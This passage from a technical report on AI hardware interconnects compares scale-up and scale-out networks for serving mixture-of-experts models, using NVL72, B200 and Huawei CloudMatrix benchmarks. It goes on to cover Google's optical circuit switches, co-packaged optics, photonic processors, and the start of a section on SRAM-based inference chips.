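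Zuo and colleagues report that in DeepSeek R1, sending one token to one expert takes 7.5 kilobytes, and returning the result takes 14 kilobytes because it stays in a 16-bit format. A chip generating answers for 96 users at once has 96 new tokens at each step. It sends each token to eight experts, which makes 768 messages out and 768 back in every layer.

| | Data per chip | At 900 GB/s (scale-up) | At 50 GB/s (scale-out) |
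|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to experts, one layer | 5.9 MB | 0.007 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Results back, one layer | 11.0 MB | 0.012 ms | 0.22 ms |
| All 60 layers | 1,015 MB | 1.1 ms | 20 ms |

A user who receives 20 tokens per second waits 50 milliseconds for each one, so 20 milliseconds of communication would be tolerable. At 125 tokens per second, the wait is only 8 milliseconds. Some software drafts an extra token at each step, which might allow 14 milliseconds per step, but that is still too short for the scale-out link. The chips can hide the delay from an exchange by working on tokens that have already arrived, but only if the exchange takes no longer than the arithmetic.

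Spreading the experts across more chips helps because it adds memory bandwidth. In a large batch nearly every expert gets some tokens, so the chips must read nearly all the weights at every step. At 4 bits, DeepSeek R1's weights take up 336 gigabytes. Eight B200s need 5.2 milliseconds to read them, while 32 need only 1.3, which saves about four milliseconds per step. Over scale-up links, communication takes about as long with 32 chips as with eight, so it doesn't cancel the saving. Over scale-out links, communication could take up to 19 milliseconds longer, nearly five times the time saved on reading.

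Link bandwidth doesn't matter much for very small batches. With one token per chip, even the slow link takes only about 0.2 milliseconds to carry the data for all 60 layers, and the fixed delay in starting each message matters more than bandwidth.

### NVL72 against eight-GPU servers

Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs on one scale-up network. The GB200 version has 18 trays of four Blackwell GPUs and nine trays of switches. The switches connect every GPU to every other, unlike the neighbour-to-neighbour links of the TPU's torus. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive another 900, and Epoch AI notes that all 72 can do so at the same time. (Nvidia's usual figure of 1.8 terabytes per second adds the two directions together.)

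An ordinary B200 server has links as fast as the NVL72's, but they join only eight GPUs. Traffic to any other server runs at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, 18 times slower. Since the two systems use nearly the same GPUs, comparing them is a fairly good test of the effect of network size.

In May 2026 SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1 on both systems as part of InferenceX, its public inference benchmark. The model was in a 4-bit format, prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each, and both systems used separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Throughput in the table includes prompt tokens. The last column uses SemiAnalysis's cost estimates of $2.21 per GPU-hour for an NVL72 and $1.95 for a B200 server.

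| Response speed (tokens/s per user) | NVL72 (tokens/s per GPU) | B200 server (tokens/s per GPU) | NVL72 relative to B200 | Same, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
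| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The larger network helps a lot between about 100 and 175 tokens per second and very little outside that range. At the slow end, batches are so large that each expert gets plenty of tokens wherever it is placed. Both systems did best there with the experts spread over only four GPUs, so the NVL72 made little use of its larger network. At the fast end, batches are small and eight GPUs are enough. In between, the NVL72 spread the experts over up to 32 GPUs, while the B200 servers never used more than eight.

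The peak lead of 4.39 times is uncertain because SemiAnalysis lists no NVL72 measurement between 91 and 164 tokens per second, so its figure for 125 is interpolated. Near those two speeds, the NVL72's lead was about 1.7 and 2.3 times. The true peak is probably higher than both but could be well below four.

In an earlier round of the benchmark, in February, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026, *InferenceX v2*) found that a GPU in an NVL72 produced almost three times as much as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130. By May the lead at 60 had shrunk to 20%, and the largest lead was at 125. The GPUs had not changed, so the difference must come from software and settings.

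SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a 3.1-fold advantage for the NVL72 at around 30 tokens per second on a model with a trillion weights. This is weaker evidence about networks because only the NVL72 ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and its best result used eight GPUs for decode, which would fit in an ordinary server.

A larger network does not increase speed when serving one user at a time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test in which one server with eight B200s reached 340 tokens per second using TileRT, software designed for single-user speed. The fastest earlier result was 181 tokens per second, from a GB300 NVL72 running conventional software.

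### Agents weaken the case for the rack

Trainium3 did well in AgentX, the agent version of InferenceX, which tests systems on recorded coding sessions. The system has already processed most of each long prompt, so performance depends heavily on how well it stores and finds KV caches. In August 2026, the results varied by model.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion weights, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's most competitive systems were its racks. Some GB300 setups spread decode over 32 GPUs. For MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, eight-GPU servers with B200s or B300s produced more output per dollar than the racks. The best setup split the model over two B300s. At 4 bits per weight, M3 takes up about 216 gigabytes, and two B300s have 576 gigabytes of memory, so the model did not need a large network.

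Software is also part of the explanation. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, the bottleneck in the racks can be Dynamo, the Nvidia software that assigns requests to GPUs. Its workload grows with the number and length of the conversations in progress. Engineers also had not yet tuned the software for spreading M3 over many GPUs, so the racks' performance may improve. But a buyer pays for the whole network whether or not the software can use it.

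Memory capacity also affects how much a rack benefits from its network. The GB300 NVL72 has the same number of GPUs and the same link speed as the GB200 version, but 50% more memory. It delivered up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro, mainly because the extra memory allowed a better division of the work, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*.

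### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei uses a bigger network to compensate for weaker chips. US export controls deny the company access to the best chip factories and restrict its supply of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak speed of about 0.76 H100e, compared with 2.5 for a B200. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of these Ascend chips in one scale-up network that fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches.

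Each server has eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips. Every switch chip has 16 links to a second level of switches, and each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for each of the system's 48 servers. Data sent between any two servers therefore passes through only one second-level switch. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is within 3% of the bandwidth inside a server, and that communicating between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

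The links between racks are optical. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical modules in the whole system, or 18 per chip. They add that Nvidia announced an optical system with 256 GPUs in 2022 but never put it into production, because it would have been expensive and unreliable and used a lot of power.

The next table compares a full CloudMatrix with a GB200 NVL72. The ratios for memory and power come from Patel and colleagues. Most of the totals are each chip's specifications multiplied by the number of chips. The power figures are based on an NVL72 drawing the full 132 kilowatts its power shelves can supply.

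| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| HBM | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, each direction | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Power | about 540 kW | about 130 kW | 4.1 |

CloudMatrix has the higher total on every measure, but its lead in arithmetic depends on the number format. The B200 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and the Ascend 910C has no 4-bit mode, so the NVL72 is about 25% faster when each system uses its fastest format.

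### How well it runs a large model

Zuo's team, from Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 160 of them for decode. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two processor dies, so decode ran on 320 dies. Each die held a single expert, and some of these were duplicates of the busiest experts. Each user received about 20 tokens per second, and each chip produced a total of 1,943 tokens per second.

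That is close to published results for Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The H100 produced 2,172 tokens per second in a similar test, though each user got slightly slower responses. The H800, a version for China with slower links, produced 2,325 in a test and 1,850 in DeepSeek's everyday service.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise a different measure, output divided by peak arithmetic speed, by which the Ascend beats the H100 by 17%. This measure favours the Ascend because decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the Ascend has 3.2 terabytes per second, almost as much as the H100's 3.35. Per unit of memory bandwidth, it produced 6% less than the H100 and 13% less than the H800 in its test. Matching the H100 this closely with a weaker chip and less mature software is still a good result, and the network made it possible to spread the experts so widely.

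Faster responses reduce each chip's output. When the researchers required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output per chip fell by 72%, to 538 tokens per second.

The published figures also allow a rough comparison with the NVL72. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens, each Ascend chip doing decode produced 2,733 tokens per second and would need about half of another chip for prefill. At that rate, a full CloudMatrix would produce about 700,000 tokens per second. Based on SemiAnalysis's test, an NVL72 would produce about 510,000 at a similar response speed. CloudMatrix would therefore produce roughly 40% more tokens with four times the power, or about a third as many per unit of energy. The NVL72 benefited from 4-bit numbers and software about a year newer, so the hardware gap may be somewhat smaller.

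The network also makes it easier to reuse stored conversations, known as KV caches. In an ordinary cluster, a GPU can read a KV cache from its own server's main memory at about 256 gigabytes per second, but from another server's memory at only about 25 gigabytes per second. The software therefore tries to send each request to the server that already holds its cache, but that server may be busy. In CloudMatrix, all the chips can read from a shared pool of memory at the same speed, so any free chip can take the request.

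### What the network cannot make up for

CloudMatrix does not fix the Ascend's poor energy efficiency, and its optical links use even more power. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters less in China, where electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce.

The chip shortage is a more serious problem, because a better network only gets more out of the chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. Somala and Bye (2026) put the overall gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and consider it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

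Software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has served R1 successfully, but its engineers tuned the software for that one finished model, which is a much narrower task than training a new one.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will join up to 8,192 chips and should arrive at the end of 2026. Huawei specifies a link speed of one terabyte per second per chip, slightly more than in a GB200 NVL72. But a GPU in the NVL72 can use its full link speed to reach any other GPU. The SuperPoD is too big for that, so Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. A chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant pod passes through shared links that may be congested.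 Huawei has not published the speeds needed to judge how serious this congestion could be.

Nvidia is enlarging its network more cautiously. Its Rubin rack still has 72 GPUs but doubles the speed of each link. A 576-GPU system should follow in 2028, using copper inside each rack and optics between racks.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much computing power these systems provide in practice at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on each building from satellite images. They used its type, size and number to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electrical power the computers inside could use. They then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before each building opened.

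They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were running at Horinger by November 2026. Together these chips provide the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese data centres they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed this. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Horinger estimate. The top of the Horinger range would be about 12% of Colossus 2.

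The three operating buildings can supply 170 megawatts to their computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.7 for a GB200 NVL72. The same power could run more than 230,000 H100e of Nvidia racks. A fourth building should open in December 2026, and Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, partly with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips.

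Horinger had used only about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, so the site is weak evidence of Huawei's total capacity. Huawei's documents describe large "hypernode" servers there, probably of the CloudMatrix type, but even with these, the site remains far behind the largest American ones.

### Scale-out networks

Scale-up networks currently join tens or hundreds of GPUs, while training clusters have tens or hundreds of thousands. Traffic between GPUs on different scale-up networks uses the scale-out network, which in a GB300 cluster gives each GPU 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of its bandwidth inside the rack.

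The two main technologies are InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and Nvidia is its dominant supplier. An InfiniBand sender transmits only when the receiver has room for the data, so congestion rarely causes losses. Standard Ethernet drops data when a switch is overloaded, and the sender must resend it. AI clusters use improved versions of Ethernet that avoid most of these losses and, like InfiniBand, let one chip write directly into another's memory. Ethernet's main attraction is that many companies make it, which keeps prices down.

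The choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet seems to matter less than the size of the scale-up group. Both offer 50 gigabytes per second per GPU in the generation used for the B200 tests. In 2024 Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s, one with each technology, and said that neither network held back its large AI jobs. Huawei chose a form of Ethernet to connect one CloudMatrix to another.

Switches have become fast enough to keep these networks fairly simple. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip that began shipping in 2025, carries 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second or 512 ports of 200 gigabits. Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits, but it combines several switch chips.

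The number of ports on each switch limits how many accelerators a network can join. In a network with two levels of switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper level. With P ports per switch, the network can join up to P × P / 2 accelerators, which is 8,192 with 128 ports and 131,072 with 512. A switch with 128 ports at 800 gigabits can instead provide 512 ports at 200 gigabits. Operators can therefore split each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into four 200-gigabit ones, each on a separate parallel network. Each accelerator keeps its total bandwidth, and two levels of switches are enough for 131,072 accelerators. A third level would add switches, optical modules and delay.

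Networking accounts for a substantial share of AI hardware spending. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia earned $8.2 billion from networking, 16% of its $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue. The networking figure covers the links inside its racks and the networks between them. Broadcom's AI revenue in its third quarter of 2026 included about $4.5 billion from products other than custom accelerators, mostly network chips. Neither company's figure measures networking's share of spending on a whole data centre, because buyers often combine one company's accelerators with another's switches.

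Clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, even with a good network. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. Utilisation was 43% with 8,192 GPUs and 41% with 16,384. Meta had kept the total batch the same size, so each GPU had half as many tokens to work on between exchanges. Doubling the number of GPUs made training about 1.9 times as fast. The loss was small, but Meta had put a lot of work into the network and software, and less experienced operators may lose more.

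Breakdowns also become more frequent. Over 54 days, Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because its software saved progress regularly and restarted most jobs automatically. If parts failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a job using all of them would stop about every half hour.

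## Optical switches and co-packaged optics

Links between racks mostly run over optical fibre, while links inside a rack mostly run over copper. Copper is cheaper and uses less power, but it can't carry fast signals far. Signals weaken as they travel along a wire, and faster signals weaken more, so every increase in speed shortens the distance copper can cover. At 200 gigabits per second per wire, that distance is at most two metres, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). This is why Nvidia puts 72 GPUs into one rack. A kilometre of glass fibre, by contrast, absorbs less than a tenth of the light passing through it.

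Chips work with electricity, so signals sent over fibre must be converted to light and back, which takes energy. Optical circuit switches avoid some of these conversions, and co-packaged optics makes them use less energy. Photonic processors use light for the arithmetic as well.

### A bit's path through a plug-in module

Most optical links end in plug-in modules, small metal boxes that slot into the front of a switch or server. Inside the switch chip, a circuit called a SerDes collects bits from many slow wires and sends them down one fast wire. The signal then crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board to reach the module. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss along this path at up to 22 decibels, and at that level less than 1% of the signal's power arrives.

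The module's digital signal processor (DSP) recovers the data the chip sent, corrects the timing and outputs a clean signal. A driver amplifies this signal, and a modulator uses it to vary the brightness of a laser beam. The beam usually has four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. At the far end of the fibre, a detector turns the light back into current, and another DSP cleans up the signal before it crosses more copper to the next chip.

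An 800-gigabit module draws about 16 watts, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. Patel and colleagues estimate that 6 to 7 of those watts go to the digital signal processor (DSP), which corrects signal degradation from a few centimetres of copper.

Plug-in optical modules would use far too much power inside a rack like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each GPU can send 7.2 terabits per second to the others, which would take nine modules at the GPU and nine more at the switches. Those 18 modules would draw about 290 watts, almost a quarter of the 1,200 watts the GPU itself uses.

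### Google's optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet of data, which it can only do electrically, so it must convert incoming light into an electrical signal and then back into light. An optical circuit switch avoids both conversions by reflecting the light from one fibre into another.

Google's version, Palomar, contains arrays of tiny movable mirrors. One mirror reflects light from an incoming fibre onto a second mirror, which aims it into an outgoing fibre. Tilting the mirrors sends the light to a different fibre. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mirrors switch in milliseconds and that each Palomar has 128 working ports and eight spares. Light travels both ways through each fibre, which halves the number of cables and ports.

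The switch can't read packet addresses, so it keeps the same two fibres joined until an operator changes the connection. This would be a serious limitation for internet traffic, but it matters less for a training job, which exchanges data between the same neighbouring chips for days or weeks. The mirrors also reflect light the same way at any data rate, so Google can keep the switches when it upgrades to faster links.

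Each 64-chip cube in a TPU pod has 96 optical links. In TPU v4, links at matching positions on opposite faces go to the same switch, so each cube connects to 48 switches and uses two ports on each. A switch with 128 ports can serve 64 cubes, which gives the pod its 4,096 chips. The switches lengthen the torus by connecting one cube's right face to another cube's left face, and close the loop by connecting the last cube back to the first.

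This arrangement lets Google work around broken parts. Every four TPUs depend on one host, an ordinary computer that controls them, so a pod has 1,024 hosts. Suppose that users want to run jobs of 1,024 chips, and that fixed wiring divides the pod into four quarters. A quarter can run a job only if all 256 of its hosts are working. With optical switches, any 16 working cubes will do. The table shows the average share of chips that could run such jobs, assuming that hosts fail independently:

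| Time each host is working | Fixed wiring | Optical switches |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 8% | 75% |
| 99.5% | 28% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 77% | 84% |

Jouppi and colleagues also found 75% for the first two rows. At 99.0%, about 54 of the 64 cubes are working at any moment, enough for three jobs but not four. Larger jobs gain less. Only one job of 2,048 chips would fit, leaving half the pod for smaller jobs or spares.

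The switches can also change a pod's shape to suit the job. A job on 512 chips can use a cube of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, or a long block of 4 × 4 × 32 if it splits the model by layer. Google can also "twist" the torus by connecting some of the wraparound links to different cubes, which shortens the longest routes. When every chip sends data to every other, twisting raised throughput by 63% on 128 chips and by 31% on 256. About 28% of the jobs that Google sampled on one day in November 2022 used a twisted torus.

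Jouppi and colleagues report speedups of 1.2 to 2.3 times from choosing a better shape, but they changed the models' settings at the same time, so the switches account for only part of the gain. The whole optical system, including modules and fibre, made up less than 5% of the supercomputer's cost and less than 3% of its power. Google could also start using each cube as soon as technicians had installed it, whereas the previous generation couldn't run anything until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place.

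Google sets the shape once, before each job begins. The mirrors move almost instantly, but rearranging a torus takes about ten seconds in total, according to Lockwood. That is much too slow to redirect traffic in the middle of a calculation.

Google still uses the technology to connect its newest chips. It connects the 36 groups of chips in a pod of TPU 8i, the inference chip (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026). It also connects pods of 9,600 TPU 8t training chips. When one of those training chips fails, the system replaces it with a spare and restarts the job from its last saved state (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

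Google is probably the only company that links more than 1,000 AI chips this way, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Start-ups are trying to change that, including Salience Labs, which is developing a switch for AI systems (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*).

Optical circuit switches increase the number of chips that can work on large jobs, but they don't appear in counts of H100-equivalents because they add no arithmetic speed. For 1,024-chip jobs, the gain in the table is about 9% with very reliable hosts and much larger with unreliable ones. Google's large pods depend on these switches today, so they already add to usable computing power, though mostly at Google.

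### Moving the optics next to the chip

Co-packaged optics keeps the ordinary electrical switch but moves the parts that convert signals to light, together called an optical engine, from the front panel into the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then crosses millimetres of wire instead of 15 to 30 centimetres. By NVIDIA's figures, this reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the signal's power arrives and the link no longer needs a DSP.

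The lasers usually stay outside the package because they fail more often than the other parts. Nvidia's Quantum-X switch has 18 removable laser modules, each supplying light to eight of its 144 ports.

The next table compares the energy optical parts use per bit, with makers' claims in separate rows from other evidence. Most figures are the reported watts divided by the data rate. For Nvidia's claim, this assumes that each interface carries 1.6 terabits per second.

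| | Plug-in module | Co-packaged optics | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of Broadcom's Bailly switch | 18.8 pJ | 6.8 pJ | 64% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate for Nvidia's Quantum-X | 20–21 pJ | 5–6 pJ | 73% |
| Nvidia's claim | 18.8 pJ | 5.6 pJ | 70% |
| Broadcom's claim for Bailly | – | – | 70% |

The makers' claims are fairly close to what Meta found. Nvidia has since claimed a fivefold improvement in power efficiency, or an 80% saving, but no outside measurement supports that yet.

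These figures leave out the circuits inside the switch chip that drive the signal, and some co-packaged designs look worse when those circuits are included. In designs that need long wires to spread signals from the chip's edge, the total is about the same as for linear plug-in modules, according to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025). Linear modules keep the usual plug-in housing but remove the DSP and rely on the switch chip to send a cleaner signal. This saves an estimated 25 to 50% of the module's power, but few operators have adopted them.

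Copper links still use less energy than optical ones over the distances copper can reach. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives 5 picojoules per bit for a one-metre copper link, including the circuits at its ends. The same study reports an experimental optical engine that uses 0.9 picojoules per bit, at about half the speed per channel of Nvidia's and Broadcom's products. If such engines reach full speed in mass production, optical links could use less energy than copper even inside a rack.

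### Reliability tests

Operators worry more about breakdowns than power, because a failed link can stop a training job on thousands of chips. Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches, each with 128 ports running at 400 gigabits per second. Broadcom (2025) announced that the ports had run for a combined one million hours without a "flap", or brief loss of connection.

Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours. Patel and colleagues report that the co-packaged optics averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with about 550,000 for plug-in modules. A three-level network for 100,000 accelerators has about a million ports of this size. At those rates, a port would fail every half hour with plug-in modules and every 2.6 hours with co-packaged optics.

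The 15 million hours came from only 15 switches running for about 11 months in a laboratory, where there is less dust and the temperature varies less than in a working data centre. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said the company had seen no failures that it couldn't repair. But according to Converge Digest, he added that the more important measure is how often a link goes down for any reason, including faults in the software that controls it.

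Lambda, a cloud company, has since tested Nvidia's switches against plug-in optics. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports that throughput was the same, delays were 4 to 10% shorter, and the optical parts ran at 36°C instead of 51°C. Cooler parts generally last longer, but the announcement's claim of "up to 15x higher reliability" comes from Nvidia, not from Lambda's tests. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not publish the test dates or the actual delays.

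### What had shipped by late 2026

Broadcom began delivering Bailly commercially in March 2024, but shipments were still limited in July 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026). By then Nvidia was shipping its Spectrum-X Ethernet version to selected partners. Nvidia says that switch is in "full production" and names CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle among the first customers.

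The largest known installation is Lambda's cluster in Quebec, announced in November 2026, which connects just over 10,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. A cluster of this size needs only 216 switches, so it shows that the technology works in regular use but not that factories can make it in large numbers.

One obstacle to co-packaged optics is repair. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module within minutes, but if a co-packaged optical engine fails, the operator may have to replace the whole switch, taking dozens of working ports out of service. Removable lasers solve part of this problem.

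Yield is another problem. Bailly has eight optical engines in one package with an expensive switch chip. If 5% of the engines were faulty after assembly, about a third of the packages would contain at least one of them. Only a few suppliers can make the engines in volume, and the engines compete with AI chips for advanced packaging capacity, according to 许 in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货，光引擎良率、先进封装产能成关键因素*.

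Lasers may also run short. In November 2026 the chip company Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes the laser chips for Nvidia's switches, for $115 billion in shares. Uko (2026), in *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*, expects the deal to close in the first half of 2028. Given the price, Marvell probably expects optical links to become a very large business.

Customers have little financial reason to adopt co-packaged optics quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical engines and lasers for one Nvidia switch cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, about half as much as the $72,000 of plug-in modules they replace. But with Nvidia's typical profit margin added, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000. Buyers also have more bargaining power with plug-in modules, because many companies make them and only a few sell co-packaged switches.

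### Power for 100,000 accelerators

Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs with a three-level network draws 435 megawatts, excluding cooling. The whole network uses about 9% of that, or 39 megawatts, including 17 megawatts for the plug-in optical modules.

Co-packaged switches would eliminate 84% of the power used by the modules, because only a separate network for storage and outside traffic would still use them. The optical engines and lasers would raise the switches' own power use by 23%. Co-packaged switches would also make it easier to build the network with two levels instead of three.

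| | Plug-in modules, three levels | Co-packaged, three levels | Co-packaged, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in modules | 8.5 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Switches and other network parts | 11.1 MW | 13.7 MW | 8.8 MW |
| Whole network | 19.6 MW | 15.1 MW | 10.2 MW |
| Power saved | – | 4.5 MW | 9.4 MW |
| Extra accelerators | – | 2,100 | 4,500 |

In the three-level network, optics would use about 4 megawatts instead of 8.5, counting the 2.6 megawatts that the engines and lasers add to the switches. Each GPU needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, so the saving could power about 2,100 more GPUs, or 2% more.

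The two-level network allows an increase of 4.5%, but about half of that comes from removing a level of switches. Operators can also remove that level using ordinary switches, though the cabling is more complicated.

Even 2,100 may be slightly too high. If the accelerators' own network cards kept their plug-in modules, those 100,000 modules, at 16 watts each, would use another 1.6 megawatts and reduce the three-level saving by about a third.

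Lambda estimates much larger savings. In its *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, each co-packaged switch uses 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0, and a cluster of 41,472 GPUs saves enough power for 3,137 more. For 100,000 GPUs, that would be about 7,600 more. But Lambda counts only the 1,400 watts that each GPU chip uses, not the rest of the server. Its power saving at this scale, 10.6 megawatts, is also larger than Patel and colleagues' estimate of the power used by all the plug-in modules together. The 7.0 kilowatts may be a maximum rating, or may include cooling fans that the liquid-cooled version doesn't need.

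Co-packaged optics probably saves Lambda's cluster in Quebec enough power for a few hundred GPUs. Nvidia makes millions of GPUs a year, so the technology adds practically nothing to the world's AI computing capacity today.

### Larger scale-up networks

The bigger gain could come from using co-packaged optics in scale-up networks. At Bailly's 5.4 watts per 800 gigabits per second, replacing the copper links in an NVL72 would take about 100 watts per GPU, instead of 290 with plug-in modules. That is still more than copper uses, but the GPUs would no longer have to fit within two metres of each other. Designers could join several racks into one scale-up network and wouldn't have to concentrate so much heat in each rack.

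TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) also expects scale-up networks, rather than the switches now on sale, to account for most of the volume. Patel and colleagues believe that Amazon's Trainium4 will use co-packaged links from the start-up Celestial AI. Nvidia, which has the most experience with copper, is in less of a hurry to adopt such links.

Huawei's Ascend 960 system, announced in September 2026, uses near-packaged optics, in which the optical engine sits close to the chip but remains a separate part, according to Huxiu's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026). This saves less energy than co-packaged optics but should make repairs easier.

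### Computing with light

Photonic processors use light to multiply and add. A simple version represents each input as the brightness of a beam and each weight as the fraction of light a filter lets through. A beam of brightness 0.8 that passes through a filter set to 0.5 comes out at 0.4. A second beam of brightness 0.6 that passes through a filter set to 0.25 comes out at 0.15. A detector that collects both beams measures 0.55, the sum of the two products. A grid of these filters can multiply a whole matrix almost as fast as light crosses the chip.

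Precision is difficult for an optical processor. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 16-bit number has 65,536, so a small amount of noise in the light can change the answer. The processor also needs electronic memory, and converting numbers to light and back takes time and energy.

In April 2025, *Nature* published two large demonstrations of computing with light. In one, the American company Lightmatter used its optical processor to run the image classifier ResNet, the text model BERT and a program that learned to play Atari games. The processor used a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scaling factor, and on many tasks it was nearly as accurate as 32-bit electronic hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second using about 80 watts. An H100 does about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second and, by its rated power, about 1.7 times as many per watt.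 Lightmatter showed that computing with light can be accurate enough for real AI models, but has not yet shown that it saves energy.

The other processor, from the Shanghai company Lightelligence, had more than 16,000 optical components and multiplied 64 × 64 matrices up to a billion times per second, with a delay as short as 3 nanoseconds. Lightelligence used it for optimisation puzzles known as Ising problems, in which each step depends on the one before and short delays matter a great deal. It did not run a language model. At full speed it could do about 8 trillion operations per second, less than half a percent of an H100's 8-bit peak.

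In September 2025, Microsoft described in *Nature* a computer that combines light and analogue electronics. It classified simple images, reconstructed medical scans and solved a problem in settling financial transactions. The AI models it ran had at most 4,096 weights, compared with billions in a language model. Microsoft projects that a larger version, which nobody has built, could be about 100 times as energy-efficient as a GPU.

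Photonic processors currently add nothing measurable to AI computing capacity. Lightmatter itself now puts much of its effort into optical links. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) describes switch and accelerator trays that use the company's co-packaged optics, with electronic chips still doing the arithmetic.

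## Chips built for fast text generation: Groq and Cerebras

A larger scale-up network speeds up decode by letting more chips read a model's weights at the same time. Two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, took the more drastic step of moving the weights from HBM to SRAM, the memory built into the processor itself. For years both companies sold little compared with Nvidia. In 2026, Nvidia brought out a product based on Groq's design, OpenAI committed more than $20 billion to Cerebras, and Amazon introduced an SRAM chip of its own.

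### Fast memory that holds very little

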